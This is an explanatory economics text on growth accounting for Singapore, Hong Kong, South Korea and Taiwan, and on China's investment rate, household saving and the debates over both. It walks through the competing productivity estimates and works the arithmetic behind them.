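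*The Tyranny of Numbers* (Young 1994) reports that between 1966 and 1990 Singapore's output grew by 8.5 percent a year, its capital by 11.5 percent and its labour by 5.7 percent. Capital earned 53 percent of income and labour the rest, so capital contributed 0.53 × 11.5 = 6.1 percentage points of annual growth and labour 0.47 × 5.7 = 2.7 points. The total of 8.8 points is slightly more than output grew, so total factor productivity (TFP) fell by about 0.3 percent a year.

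Young's measure of labour gives more weight to workers whose age and education earned them higher pay, so it grew faster than the number of workers, which rose by 4.5 percent a year. In 1966 more than half of Singapore's workers had no schooling, and by 1990 two-thirds had at least some secondary education. Without this weighting, the benefits of schooling would be counted in TFP, along with any other unmeasured inputs and errors.

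### Hong Kong and Singapore

Young (1992) first found the problem by comparing Hong Kong and Singapore in *A Tale of Two Cities*. Both had been British colonies with mostly Chinese immigrant populations. They had similar incomes per person in 1960, which then grew by about 6 percent a year until 1985. But Young found that Hong Kong had invested around 20 percent of its GDP throughout, while Singapore's rate had climbed to 43 percent by 1984 on the measure he used, so Singapore's people had given up far more consumption for about the same growth.

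In Young's basic calculation, total factor productivity accounted for 35 percent of Hong Kong's growth between 1971 and 1990 and −8 percent of Singapore's between 1970 and 1990. The real return on capital in Singapore fell from about 40 percent at the end of the 1960s to between 7 and 13 percent for most of the 1980s, while the return in Hong Kong was still above 20 percent.

Young thought Singapore had changed industries too quickly. Workers and managers usually need years of practice to get the most out of a new technology, and Singapore's government kept pushing the economy into the next one. The country made no computer parts in 1980 but was the world's largest exporter of disk drives by 1983. Between 1967 and 1986, employment shifted between manufacturing industries about two and a half times as fast in Singapore as in Hong Kong. A factory could therefore improve every year while the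 economy as a whole showed no gain, because people kept moving to jobs they had not yet learned.

He also considered whether these rapid changes had made machines obsolete early, which would mean the actual capital stock was smaller than his estimate. When he assumed faster depreciation, Singapore's estimated TFP rose but remained far below Hong Kong's.

But the two cities were less alike than their histories suggest. Only about a fifth of Hong Kong's workers had no schooling in 1966. Industrialists who fled Shanghai after the war had also brought their foremen and technicians, and had redirected their existing machinery orders to Hong Kong. Some of Hong Kong's apparently better return on investment was probably a return on skills people had acquired in Shanghai.

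### The four economies

Young then extended the work to South Korea and Taiwan in what he called "a fairly boring and tedious paper". The table gives his estimates for 1966 to 1990 (1991 for Hong Kong). The figures for South Korea and Taiwan leave out farming.

| | Output, % a year | Capital, % a year | Labour, % a year | Capital's share of income, % | TFP, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 7.3 | 8.0 | 3.2 | 37 | 2.3 |
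| Singapore | 8.5 | 11.5 | 5.7 | 53 | −0.3 |
| South Korea | 10.4 | 13.7 | 6.4 | 32 | 1.6 |
| Taiwan | 9.1 | 12.3 | 5.1 | 29 | 1.9 |

In the journal version, Young (1995) estimated that total factor productivity (TFP) grew 0.2 percent a year in Singapore and 1.7 percent in South Korea. These rates were not unusual by post-war standards. The studies he used for comparison found TFP growth of 4.1 percent a year in Japan and 3.7 percent in Germany up to 1973, 2.0 percent in Brazil up to 1980, and 1.4 percent in the United States.

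Earlier researchers had found TFP growth of about 4 percent a year in South Korea in the 1960s. Young traced much of the difference between their estimates and his to farmland. In one of those studies, land and farm inventories made up 68 percent of the country's capital in 1959. Because the amount of land doesn't grow, total capital appeared to rise by only 3.4 percent a year, while nonresidential buildings and machinery were growing by more than 10 percent. The slower measured growth in capital meant that more of the growth in output was counted as productivity.

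Taiwan's official statisticians assumed that a civil servant's output grew each year, by 4.4 percent on Young's estimate. Most countries assume that it stays about the same, because it isn't sold and so has no market price. Switching to the usual assumption cut Taiwan's TFP growth from 2.4 percent to the 1.9 percent in the table.

An economy did not have to invest 40 percent of its output to grow as fast as Singapore. Taiwan's investment rate peaked at 27 percent of GDP in 1975 and then hovered around 20 percent, yet its output per person grew by 6.8 percent a year, slightly faster than Singapore's 6.6 percent. Output per worker grew by 4.7 percent a year in Hong Kong and 4.0 percent in Singapore, where much of the growth in output per person came from more people taking jobs.

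But Taiwan's growth depended on accumulating capital too. Its capital stock grew even faster than Singapore's, because investing 20 percent of output enlarges a small stock more quickly than a large one. Its much higher TFP figure also depends heavily on the weight given to capital. If capital had earned 53 percent of income in Taiwan, as it did in Singapore, the same growth rates would have given TFP growth of 0.2 percent a year instead of 1.9. With the same capital share, Hong Kong's figure would have fallen only to 1.6 percent. Changing the weights therefore removes most of Taiwan's advantage over Singapore but not Hong Kong's.

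### Krugman's forecast

In 1994 Paul Krugman brought Young's findings to a wide audience with *The Myth of Asia's Miracle*, an essay in *Foreign Affairs*. He compared Singapore with the Soviet Union, which had also grown quickly by mobilising people and capital before slowing down. In Kasa's summary, such growth limits itself because a country runs out of new workers and then meets diminishing returns to capital.

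Singapore had made changes that it could not repeat. The share of its population at work nearly doubled, from 27 percent in 1966 to 51 percent in 1990, and its investment rate roughly quadrupled between 1960 and 1984.

Growth accounting can also give a rough idea of how much growth would be left. Suppose the investment rate stops rising and capital eventually grows at the same pace as output. Setting g_K equal to g_Y in the formula gives

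g_Y − g_L = g_TFP / (1 − α)

so output per unit of labour grows at the rate of TFP growth divided by labour's share of income. With Young's figures, that is 3.7 percent a year for Hong Kong, 2.7 percent for Taiwan, 2.4 percent for South Korea and slightly less than zero for Singapore. Krugman's comparison with the Soviet Union fits only Singapore well. The other three had enough productivity growth to keep getting richer at a normal pace for a developed country or better, and in South Korea and Taiwan it had improved in the 1980s.

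Singapore's growth had already begun to slow by the time Krugman wrote, falling from 12.5 percent a year in the late 1960s to 8.5 percent in the 1970s and 6.8 percent in the 1980s. Output per unit of labour, adjusted for schooling, grew by 9.2 percent a year in the late 1960s and by 0.2 percent a year in the 1980s.

### Measuring productivity from wages and rents

Chang-Tai Hsieh doubted that the return on capital in Singapore had fallen as far as Young's figures implied. All income goes to either workers or the owners of capital, so if an economy produces more from the same inputs, somebody's pay per unit of input has to rise. If productivity is flat, workers can get a raise only if capital earns less. TFP growth can therefore be calculated from prices instead of quantities:

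g_TFP = αg_r + (1 − α)g_w

where g_w is the growth of real wages and g_r is the growth of the real rental price of capital, meaning what it costs to use a machine or building for a year. Economists call this the dual method and Young's the primal method. If the data are consistent, the two must give the same answer.

In Young's numbers for Singapore, capital grew 3.0 percentage points a year faster than output while its share of income hardly changed, so income per unit of capital must have fallen by 3.0 percent a year, or by half over 24 years. Income per unit of labour rose by 2.8 percent a year. The dual calculation gives 0.53 × (−3.0) + 0.47 × 2.8 = −0.3 percent, the same as before.

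Income per unit of capital in that example is only inferred from the national accounts. Hsieh (2002), in *What Explains the Industrial Revolution in East Asia?*, instead estimated rental prices from market data. The owner of a $100,000 machine has to earn enough from it to cover interest on $100,000 and wear. With a real interest rate of 6 percent and depreciation of 14 percent, that comes to $20,000 a year. Interest rates and the prices of capital goods are on record, so economists can calculate this rental price without knowing how many machines the country has.

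Hsieh found that the return to capital in Singapore had stayed constant. With a constant return, the formula above gives TFP growth of 0.47 × 2.8 = 1.3 percent a year. Hsieh also used different wage data, and his final estimate for Singapore was more than 2 percentage points a year above the primal one. His estimate for Taiwan was 1 point higher, while for South Korea and Hong Kong the two methods roughly agreed. He concluded that financial controls, taxes on capital income, changes in risk and public subsidies could not explain the gap in Singapore, so he thought the national accounts had overstated investment.

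### Young's answer and a possible reconciliation

Young had already replied in 1998 to an early version of Hsieh's work, in *Alternative Estimates of Productivity Growth in the NICs*. He argued that Hsieh had made errors in computation and method, and that correcting them brought the dual estimates close to the primal ones even with Hsieh's own data. He defended the official investment figures and cited other evidence that rental prices had fallen.

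He objected that Hsieh had confused the rental price of capital with its return after depreciation. If the real interest rate falls from 10 percent to 5, the return halves, but the rental on the $100,000 machine falls by only about a fifth, from $24,000 to $19,000. He also argued that market interest rates could not represent the whole economy and left out important tax breaks. Hsieh's 2002 article dealt with some of these objections.

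Singapore's data had problems, many of which Young had described himself. The 1989 labour survey counted 1.28 million workers, and a census a year later counted 1.54 million. At least 40 percent of the official manufacturing output index was not corrected for price changes. Young rejected most of the published inventory figures because statisticians seemed to have adjusted them to make other totals balance.

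Even so, the error would have to be enormous for Hsieh's constant return to be right. Capital would have had to grow about as fast as output, at 8.5 percent a year instead of 11.5. Starting from the same stock in 1966, Singapore would then have had only about half as much capital in 1990 as Young calculated. Lower real investment would also mean lower real GDP, since investment is part of GDP, unless statisticians had missed something else. If nominal GDP was right but real GDP was too high, the official price index rose too slowly. Real wages, which Hsieh's calculation relies on, would then have grown more slowly than he thought.

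*Growth Accounting with Misallocation* (Fernald and Neiman, 2010) shows how both sets of data could be roughly right. It separates favoured firms, which had tax breaks, cheap capital and often little competition, from the rest of Singapore's economy. By the late 1980s, companies that were at least one-fifth state-owned produced as much as a quarter of GDP. The state port reportedly had profit margins as high as 40 percent, and it refused to let a large shipping company run its own terminal.

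Monopoly profits can make the two methods disagree. Suppose firms own $100 billion of capital, need to earn 15 percent a year on it to cover interest and wear, and earn another $15 billion a year because they face no competition. Their total earnings divided by their capital give a return of 30 percent. If their capital doubles and the monopoly profits stay the same, the return drops to 22.5 percent, even though borrowing costs have not changed. Young's method shows this fall, but Hsieh's does not. Tax breaks that grow over time have a similar effect, because they lower the cost of capital for favoured firms while market interest rates stay the same.

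Fernald and Neiman estimate that output in the favoured sector grew by almost 10 percent a year for two decades while its technology got slightly worse. Output in the rest of the economy grew by about 6 percent a year, and its technology improved. In an earlier version, *Measuring Productivity Growth in Asia* (2003), they put productivity growth in that sector at around 2.5 percent a year. For Singapore as a whole, they estimate that technology growth was slightly negative, close to Young's result.

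They had to combine incomplete data to separate the two sectors, so the sector estimates are uncertain. But their explanation doesn't require half of Singapore's capital to have been imaginary or Hsieh's interest rates to have been meaningless. It also fits a gap in returns that Young noticed in 1992. American companies were reporting returns of well over 30 percent on manufacturing in Singapore in the early 1980s, when he estimated the average return on all capital there at below 10 percent. Singaporeans, who owned much of the rest of the capital, must have been earning less than that average.

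### How trade can delay diminishing returns

Jaume Ventura's 1997 paper *Growth and Interdependence* challenged Krugman's forecast in a different way. Ventura argued that a small trading economy can keep adding capital without lowering the return on that capital, even if its technology doesn't improve. It can do this by moving into industries that use more capital per worker and exporting the products.

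Suppose a country has 1,000 workers and can make clothes or chemicals, which both sell at fixed world prices. Producing $100,000 of clothes a year takes $100,000 of capital and four workers. Producing the same value of chemicals takes $300,000 of capital and two workers. The table shows the mix that employs everyone and uses all the capital.

| Capital | Clothes | Chemicals | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
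| $50 million | $20 million | $10 million | $30 million |
| $75 million | $15 million | $20 million | $35 million |
| $100 million | $10 million | $30 million | $40 million |

Each extra $25 million of capital adds $5 million of output, so the return stays at 20 percent. The country exports the chemicals and imports clothes. In a closed economy, people would soon have more chemicals than they wanted and too few clothes, and the price of chemicals would fall. Growth accounting would attribute all of the country's growth to capital and none to TFP, but growth would not have to slow until capital reached $150 million and the country had stopped making clothes.

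The whole world can't keep up the return on capital by moving from clothes to chemicals, because it has nobody to trade with. If every country makes that move, chemicals become cheap and clothes expensive, and the return on capital falls everywhere. A country large enough to affect world prices has the same problem. Singapore, with about three million people in 1990, was small enough to avoid it in most industries.

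Singapore moved from textiles to oil refining and electronics, which fits Ventura's argument. Fernald and Neiman also find that labour's share of production costs was falling in most of the four economies, as happens when an economy shifts to industries that use more capital. Monopoly profits had hidden this fall in the usual figures. But Young estimates that the return on Singapore's capital fell a great deal, which would not have happened if trade had protected it completely. Trade probably slowed the decline, since Singapore's capital stock grew roughly sixteenfold in 24 years and was still earning around 10 percent at the end.

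### Whether Singapore invested too much

A return of 10 percent can still be well worth having. The golden rule says that an economy has too much capital only when the return falls below the growth rate, but it isn't obvious which return to use. Kasa points out that short-term American government securities had paid only a few tenths of a percent a year after inflation since the war, while the economy grew by 2 or 3 percent. By that measure the United States had far too much capital, but shares had returned about 7 percent, which implies that it did not.

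In *Assessing Dynamic Efficiency* (1989), Andrew Abel, Gregory Mankiw, Lawrence Summers and Richard Zeckhauser found a test for overinvestment that doesn't require choosing a rate. It compares what capital earns in a year, including profits, rents and interest, with what the economy invests that year. The economy is overinvesting if investment is always larger, and is not if capital's earnings are always larger.

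For example, if capital earns 33 percent of GDP and the country invests 20 percent, the owners of capital as a group can pay for all new investment and still have 13 percent of GDP left to spend. If the country invests 40 percent, the income from capital doesn't cover new investment, and workers have to contribute another 7 percent of GDP. If that goes on forever, the capital stock never provides any net income to spend.

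Abel and his colleagues found that capital income exceeded investment in all seven of the largest rich economies, including Japan. In the United States between 1975 and 1985, capital earned about 27 percent of national output and investment took about 16 percent.

Kasa applied the test to Singapore in 1997. The country had not published detailed figures for capital income, so he inferred them from an IMF economist's estimates of how much capital, labour and land contributed to output. Investment had averaged about 37 percent of GDP over 20 years, and capital income about 35.5 percent. In the early 1980s investment exceeded capital income year after year. Kasa concluded that he could not rule out overinvestment. The test could not prove it, because the capital might still earn more in the future.

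The gap of 1.5 points is small compared with the uncertainty about capital income. Kasa left out land, which earned about 9 percent of national income, because nobody had to invest to create it. Subtracting those 9 points from Young's estimate of capital's share would leave about 44 percent, and Singapore would pass comfortably. But Young's figure also includes monopoly profits, which are a poor guide to whether more capital is worthwhile. The owner of a port that charges high fees because ships have nowhere else to go would not earn the same margin on a second port. Fernald and Neiman consider a labour share of about two-thirds more typical when measured against costs. That would leave at most a third for capital, and Singapore would fail.

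Singapore may also have saved more than it needed for its investments. Hopf finds that at least 14 percent of the country's total income between 1965 and 1999 went into working capital. He estimates that Singaporeans could have cut their saving by at least 3 percent of that income without making the economy's use of capital less efficient.

François Geerolf later repeated the test for rich countries in *Reassessing Dynamic Efficiency*, with better data on land rents and on the income of the self-employed. A shopkeeper's earnings are partly a return on the shop and partly pay for working in it, and counting too much of them as capital income makes it easier for a country to pass. With these corrections, no advanced economy clearly passed. Japan and South Korea failed outright because their investment consistently exceeded their capital income, which removes much of the reassurance that the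 1989 study had offered about Japan. For most of the others the result is inconclusive, since capital income was higher in some years and investment in others.

### What happened after 1994

Krugman had predicted a gradual slowdown, so the Asian crisis, which broke out three years after his essay, was not the proof that some people took it to be. It came from short-term foreign debt, spared Taiwan and did Singapore relatively little lasting harm. *East Asian Growth Before and After the Crisis* (Crafts, 1999), a survey written just afterwards, still called the region's TFP growth "somewhat disappointing" and attributed much of the region's success to heavy investment and a favourable age structure.

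Growth did slow over the following decades, as Park and Lau (2015) also found for the four economies. Between 1966 and 1990, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan each grew by about 8.5 percent a year. According to their national accounts, growth averaged around 7 percent in the 1990s. Between 2011 and 2019, it was roughly 4 percent in Singapore and 3 percent in the other two.

This slowdown is weak support for Krugman's reasoning, because almost any theory would have predicted it. Countries have less foreign technology left to copy as they catch up with the richest, and birth rates have fallen in all three. Singapore is a better test. It had the worst productivity record, so by Krugman's reasoning it should have slowed down the most, but it did not. It grew faster than South Korea or Taiwan in the 2010s, when it was investing a much smaller share of GDP than in the 1980s. Immigration explains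 part of this, but Singapore's population was growing by only about 1 percent a year by then, so output per person was still rising by more than 2 percent. Either Singapore's productivity must have improved after 1990, or Young's estimates had been too low.

The comparison with the Soviet Union has held up worst. The Soviet economy never came close to catching up with the United States, whereas Singapore's GDP per person is now higher than the American level. GDP overstates how well Singaporeans live, because a large part of the output belongs to foreigners, who received 36 percent of it in 1990. But Singapore cut its investment rate by more than ten percentage points and kept getting richer.

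## How China invested more than 40 percent of GDP and what households gave up

China's official investment rate peaked at 46.6 percent of GDP in 2011, according to CEIC. Singapore's rate had peaked at almost the same level in 1984, but Singapore had fewer than 3 million people then, while China had more than 1.3 billion in 2011. China is the only large economy that has kept its rate above 40 percent for two decades.

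Chinese households consumed an unusually small share of output during those years, but their consumption doubled in each of the first two decades of this century. How much they gave up depends on what they could have consumed otherwise. Economists disagree about whether China consumed little because it invested so much, or invested so much because it consumed little.

### The investment rate since the 1990s

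China's official investment rate was about 34 percent of GDP in 1990, rose to 43 percent during a credit boom in 1993 and was back at 34 percent in 2000. It passed 40 percent around 2004 and jumped again after 2008, when the government responded to the global financial crisis with a huge building programme. Yicai Global's *Is China's Investment Really That Unproductive?* gives an average of 43 percent for 2000 to 2018, compared with 22 percent in advanced economies and 25 percent in other emerging economies.

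China's investment rate has fallen slowly since 2011. CEIC reports a rate of 41.1 percent of GDP in 2023 and 40.5 percent in 2024, and the IMF's *People's Republic of China 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2026) estimates 38.8 percent for 2025.

Household consumption moved in the opposite direction, falling from about 47 percent of GDP in 2000 to 35 percent in 2010 before recovering to 39 percent in 2023. The average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, was 59 percent in 2023, according to McMahon and Polk's *China's Economic Transition* (2025).

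The table applies the arithmetic used earlier for Japan, South Korea and Singapore to the official Chinese figures. The last row uses the IMF's growth rates, which include government consumption.

| | GDP, end ÷ start | Household consumption, % of GDP | Consumption, end ÷ start | Consumption growth, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–10 | 2.7 | 47 to 35 | 2.0 | 7.3 |
| 2010–19 | 1.9 | 35 to 39 | 2.1 | 8.6 |
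| 2019–25 | 1.3 | around 39 | 1.3 | 4.8 |

Consumption grew faster in the 2010s than in the 2000s, even though GDP growth was slowing, because households' share of output had stopped falling and begun to rise.

By a rough estimate, households would have consumed about 18 percent more in 2010 if investment and consumption had stayed at their 2000 shares of GDP. Over those ten years, the investment rate actually averaged about 7 percentage points above its 2000 level. *Great Housing boom of China* puts the real return on capital in this period at around 20 percent after depreciation, so the extra investment would have added about 1.4 percentage points a year to growth. Without it, GDP in 2010 would have been 12 percent smaller, but households would have consumed 47 percent of GDP instead of 35 percent.

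If the return was only 10 percent, the loss rises to about 26 percent. Households later got some of this back, because most of the buildings and machines were still in use after 2010.

### What the money bought

Most of the investment went into manufacturing, infrastructure and housing, each of which took between a fifth and a third of the total in the late 2010s. China had almost no high-speed railway in 2007 and about 48,000 kilometres by the end of 2024. It now makes more than half of the world's steel, and McMahon and Polk describe its electric vehicles, batteries and solar components as world-leading.

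Housing is harder to judge. McMahon and Polk date the end of the building boom to 2021, when demand for new homes peaked, but signs of excess appeared much earlier. The housing study found that 22.4 percent of urban homes were vacant in 2013. Owners held many of these homes as investments, expecting prices to rise.

China started with so little capital per person that even a very high investment rate left gaps. Xu Gao (2026), in *Three Questions China Must Clarify to Promote Effective Investment*, points out that China generates more electricity than any other country but less than 60 percent as much per person as the United States. Xu is the chief economist of Bank of China International and one of the best-known defenders of high investment.

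### Low incomes or high saving

Consumption as a share of GDP equals household income as a share of GDP multiplied by the share of that income households spend. Chinese households spent 68.0 percent of their income in 2025, the lowest share on record outside the pandemic, according to Trivium China's *China's two-track economy*. If consumption is 39 percent of GDP, household income must be about 57 percent of GDP. The table shows how far each share would have to move for China to reach the OECD average. The 65 and 90 percent figures are illustrative values for a rich country.

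| Household income, % of GDP | Share of income spent, % | Consumption, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 57 | 68 | 39 |
| 65 | 68 | 44 |
| 57 | 90 | 51 |
| 65 | 90 | 59 |

On these numbers, high saving explains more of the gap than low income does. The split is rough because the 68 percent comes from a household survey, and surveys tend to miss the richest families. The split may also have been different in the past. In 2007 the IMF economists Jahangir Aziz and Li Cui found that households' shrinking share of national income had lowered consumption more than rising saving.

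### Why households save so much

Before the market reforms, state enterprises and rural communes provided pensions and medical care, so families had little need to save for either. The IMF's *People's Republic of China* (2017) lists the weak safety net left by the transition as one of the main drivers of saving. The pension scheme for rural residents and people without formal jobs still pays little more than 200 yuan ($30) a month on average. *Population Aging and Pension Reforms in China* (Bonthuis, Cao and Freudenberg, 2026) calls the scheme's benefits inadequate.

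Better social insurance would increase household spending, but by less than people often suppose. The IMF's *How China's Economy Can Pivot to Consumption-led Growth* (2026) estimates that doubling social spending in rural areas would raise consumption by a cumulative 2.4 percentage points of GDP over five years.

Migrants have a further reason to save more, because China's household registration system, the *hukou*, ties access to schools, health care and benefits to the place where a person is registered. Someone who has worked in Shenzhen for 15 years may still have to pay for services that registered neighbours get cheaply, or leave a child behind in the village. The IMF estimates that giving urban status to 200 million migrants would raise consumption by another 0.6 points of GDP.

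Both estimates draw on work by Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reforms to Reduce China's High Household Savings*. Together they total 3 percentage points, compared with a 20-point gap between China and the OECD.

The one-child policy, which began in 1980, may have mattered more. Parents with one child had fewer children to support and could expect less help in old age. Taha Choukhmane, Nicolas Coeurdacier and Keyu Jin modelled these effects and found that the policy accounts for at least 30 percent of the rise in household saving. They checked the model against families who had twins under the same rules and found that these families saved less than those with one child.

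The policy also left China with many more young men than women, because some parents who wanted a son aborted female fetuses. In 2011 Shang-Jin Wei and Xiaobo Zhang argued that families with sons were saving to improve their sons' chances of marrying, often by buying a flat. They attributed about half of the rise in household saving between 1990 and 2007 to this competition. That figure can't simply be added to the 30 percent, because both are attempts to explain much of the same saving.

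Rising house prices made the flat a moving target. According to the housing study, real prices in 35 large cities rose by around 17 percent a year for a decade while incomes rose by 11 percent. At those rates, a flat that costs eight years of income at the start costs 13.5 years of income ten years later, and a 30 percent deposit on it goes from 2.4 years of income to about 4. (The official price index shows much slower growth, so this is probably near the upper end.)

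Falling home prices have not eased the pressure on families to save. McMahon and Polk argue that families used to count on their homes at least doubling in value over ten years. Now that they can't, they may save more of their wages instead. Many only children also have parents in their 70s and no siblings to share the cost of care.

### How depositors subsidised borrowers

Until 2015 the central bank capped the interest that banks could pay on deposits. Most families had few other places to put their money, because the government restricted investment abroad and the stock market was risky. The banks lent the money at low interest rates, above all to large state firms. *Financial Distortions in China* (Anzoategui, Chivakul and Maliszewski, 2015) calls the cap a major distortion and, in a passage quoted in Macrosynergy's *The root of China's financial distortions*, "a tax on household savings".

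The best-known estimate of this tax comes from *Is China Over-Investing and Does it Matter?* (Lee, Syed and Liu, 2012), which puts the hidden transfer of resources from the rest of the economy to investing companies at an average of 4 percent of GDP a year. Liu worked at a research institute under China's planning agency, which made the finding harder for officials to dismiss.

Lee and his colleagues reasoned that someone must have borne the cost of China's overinvestment, even though it had caused no banking or currency crisis. Because China financed investment from its own saving, they looked for the cost in what domestic savers earned and borrowers paid. Financial controls reduced depositors' earnings and made credit more expensive for small firms and less expensive for large companies. FT Alphaville's *IMF discovers Chinese over-investment* (2012) reports that households bore a cost of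 about 4 percent of GDP and small and medium-sized firms another 0.2 percent.

The result depends on what depositors would have earned in a free market, which nobody observed. If household deposits equal 80 percent of GDP and pay 5 percentage points too little, depositors lose 4 percent of GDP a year; if they pay 3 points too little, the loss is 2.4 percent. Michael Pettis, a finance professor at Peking University, estimated a higher loss, 5 to 8 percent, in *The IMF on Overinvestment in China* (2012). He also counted the unusually wide gap between deposit and lending rates, which helped banks recover from earlier bad loans.

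Pettis put household income at 50 percent of GDP at the time, so a transfer of 4 percent of GDP cost families one yuan for every 12.5 they received. He believed the transfer explained most of the collapse in the household share of GDP over the previous 12 years. This seems too strong, because a transfer that stays at 4 percent of GDP lowers the household share by 4 points only once, say from 54 to 50 percent. The share falls further only if the transfer grows, or as families miss out on the interest they would have earned on the lost interest.

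Low interest rates can also lead people to save more. A family that needs 500,000 yuan for a deposit on a flat has to put aside more each month when the bank pays less interest. Malhar Nabar, an IMF economist, studied Chinese provinces in 2011 and found that urban households did save more when real interest rates fell. So the ceiling may have reduced consumption both by cutting household income and by raising the share of it that people saved.

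In Anzoategui and colleagues' model, removing the ceiling raises output but does not improve the allocation of capital, because lenders still prefer firms that they expect the state to rescue.

### Wages, state profits and land

Chinese wages rose quickly, but for a long time output per worker rose faster. If output per worker grows by 10 percent a year and wages by 8 percent, a labour share of 55 percent drops to 46 percent in ten years, even though wages have more than doubled. Chong-En Bai and Zhenjie Qian found in 2010 that labour's share of national income had fallen by more than 10 percentage points since the mid-1990s. About half of that fall came from a change in how statisticians classified the income of the self-employed. Another part came from people leaving farming, where statisticians count nearly all income as pay for work.

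Some of the decline in labour's share was therefore an accounting effect or a normal part of industrialisation. Pettis and others attribute more of it to policy, including the *hukou* system, which weakened migrants' bargaining position, and a ban on independent unions.

Income that doesn't go to workers goes to the owners of capital, and in China the largest owner is the state. Xu Gao (2025), in *Why curbing investment can backfire in China*, cites the 2018 economic census, in which state-owned enterprises held 475 trillion yuan of assets, or 52 percent of all corporate assets. That was about five times GDP, so each percentage point of return on them was worth about 5 percent of GDP. Much of the return belongs to creditors, since the total includes state banks' loans. But state firms mostly reinvest their profits, while the owners of private companies can spend theirs.

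In 2011 the IMF similarly attributed high corporate saving to subsidised land, water, energy and capital, a lack of competition for state firms, and weak incentives for them to pay dividends. The government had demanded no dividends from state firms before 2008.

Some evidence suggests that state ownership should not be given too much weight. Tamim Bayoumi, Hui Tong and Shang-Jin Wei compared listed companies in 2010 and found that Chinese firms did not save significantly more, relative to their assets, than firms elsewhere. State-controlled and private companies also paid similar dividends. But the sample excluded the many unlisted state enterprises, which had more freedom to keep their profits.

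Local governments also raised money from land. The state owns all urban land, so a city could build a metro line and pay for it by selling development rights on nearby land, which the line had made more valuable. Xu Gao considers this one of the main reasons China built infrastructure so much faster than other countries. Families paid for much of this infrastructure through the price of their flats, which required years of saving and large mortgages.

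Gross land revenue reached 8.7 trillion yuan in 2021, about 7 percent of GDP, though much of it went to compensation and site preparation. The IMF's narrower measure, the additional financing governments obtained from land sales, fell from 2.4 percent of GDP in 2020 to 0.7 percent in 2024. McMahon and Polk report that local governments made up for the loss by raising fees and fines and by delaying payments to suppliers and public employees, which gave households new reasons to be cautious.

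### Pettis and Xu Gao on what causes what

Pettis and Xu Gao agree that Chinese households receive too little of the country's income. Pettis thinks policy held down household income to fund investment, mainly through cheap credit. He argues that consumption is low because the investment model requires it to be, and that its share of GDP can't rise much until the subsidies end.

Xu reverses this argument. Companies and the state keep a large share of income and do not consume it, so the government needs enough investment or exports to fill the gap between consumption and what the economy can produce. In his account, China had deflation from 1998 to 2002 because neither filled the gap. Exports then filled it until 2008, and investment did after that.

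Pettis wanted China to cut investment quickly, because every year of bad projects adds to the losses that someone eventually has to cover. He calculated that to bring investment down from 50 to 40 percent of GDP in five years, it would have to grow about 4.5 percentage points a year more slowly than GDP. If GDP grew by 7 percent a year, investment could grow by 2.3 percent. If GDP grew by 3 percent, which was closer to what he expected for the coming decade, investment would have to shrink by 1.5 percent a year.

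Xu expects that if China cut investment, builders and steelworkers would lose their jobs and spend less, and factories would close. Xu also expects the money saved to sit idle, because China has no practical way to pass it on to households.

The figures above allow a rough estimate of what happens if investment falls by 2 percent of GDP in an economy with idle capacity and unchanged exports. Households get 57 percent of any change in income and spend 68 percent of what they get, so each yuan of lost output cuts consumption by 0.39 yuan, which lowers output further. In total, GDP falls by 3.3 percent. If the government gives households the 2 percent of GDP that is no longer invested, they spend 68 percent of it and GDP falls by only about 1 percent. The government would have to give them 2.9 percent of GDP to prevent any fall.

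Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether the transfer will happen. Xu calls it the best policy and wants state firms' returns to go to consumers. Until that happens, he would have China keep investing, preferably in infrastructure and housing, because new factories would add to the glut of goods. McMahon and Polk think Beijing has rejected large-scale redistribution. Chinese officials often say Latin America stagnated because its countries built welfare states before they could afford them.

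So far the evidence favours each of them in part. The investment rate fell by more than 5 percentage points between 2011 and 2023 while the consumption share rose, so China could shift some output to households without a slump. But this took 12 years, and official growth averaged about 6 percent in the decade after Pettis wrote, twice what he had expected. More recently, the IMF's figures look the way Xu would predict:

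| % of GDP | 2023 | 2025 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| National saving | 42.6 | 42.1 |
| Investment | 41.1 | 38.8 |
| Current account surplus | 1.4 | 3.3 |

Investment fell by 2.3 points, but saving fell by only half a point, so most of the output that China stopped investing went abroad. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China too much investment also way too much savings* had warned that slowing credit and investment would not be enough unless China also reduced its saving.

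Xu's argument is weaker when he treats high saving as a reason not to worry about low returns. He notes that China saved 42 percent of its GDP in 2025, against 23 percent in the rest of the world, and that its foreign assets exceeded its foreign debts by more than $4 trillion. This makes a run by foreign lenders like the one in Thailand unlikely, but an apartment block that stands empty is still of no use, and families still went without something so that it could be built.

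A third explanation, described in *A Rebalancing Chinese Economy* (Ma, Roberts and Kelly, 2017), is that China enjoyed large income windfalls in the 2000s and saved much of them. This explanation does not depend on suppressed incomes, and it fits the rapid growth of both consumption and investment better than the view that households were squeezed. It also implies that saving will fall as the windfalls fade. National saving has fallen from about half of GDP around 2010, but households still save close to a third of their income.

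### How far to trust the accounts

Local officials in China long won promotion partly by meeting targets for growth and investment, and they also supplied the data. The national statistics bureau knew this and reduced their figures. *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (2019), by Wei Chen, Xilu Chen, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Zheng Song, tests whether the bureau reduced them enough. Hsieh had earlier questioned Singapore's investment figures.

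"A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts" re-estimates output from value-added tax records, among other data, because a company has little reason to pay tax on sales it did not make. The National Bureau of Statistics' corrections to local governments' figures looked about right until 2008. After that, local governments exaggerated more and the corrections did not keep up. The paper estimates that growth between 2010 and 2016 was 1.8 percentage points a year lower than reported, and that the investment rate in 2016 was 7 points lower, at about 36 percent of GDP instead of 43.

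Other researchers also doubt the recent growth figures, but their estimates differ widely. BOFIT's *Weekly Review 4/2026* (2026), from a research institute at the Bank of Finland, puts growth in 2025 about 1 percentage point below the official 5 percent. Rhodium Group's *China's Economy* (2025) estimates 2.5 to 3 percent for 2025 and 2.4 to 2.8 percent for 2024. Investment accounts for about two-thirds of the gap between Rhodium's estimate and the official figure for 2024. Rhodium thinks investment fell that year, while the official accounts showed it adding 1.3 percentage points to growth. Consumption accounts for most of the rest of the gap.

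The accounts may also leave out some consumption. People who own their homes consume housing without paying rent, so statisticians estimate the value of that housing. Most rich countries use the rent on similar homes. For most of this period, China used a small percentage of the building's construction cost. If a flat cost 300,000 yuan to build and would rent for 40,000 yuan a year, accounts using 2 percent of construction cost would record 6,000 yuan of consumption and miss the other 34,000.

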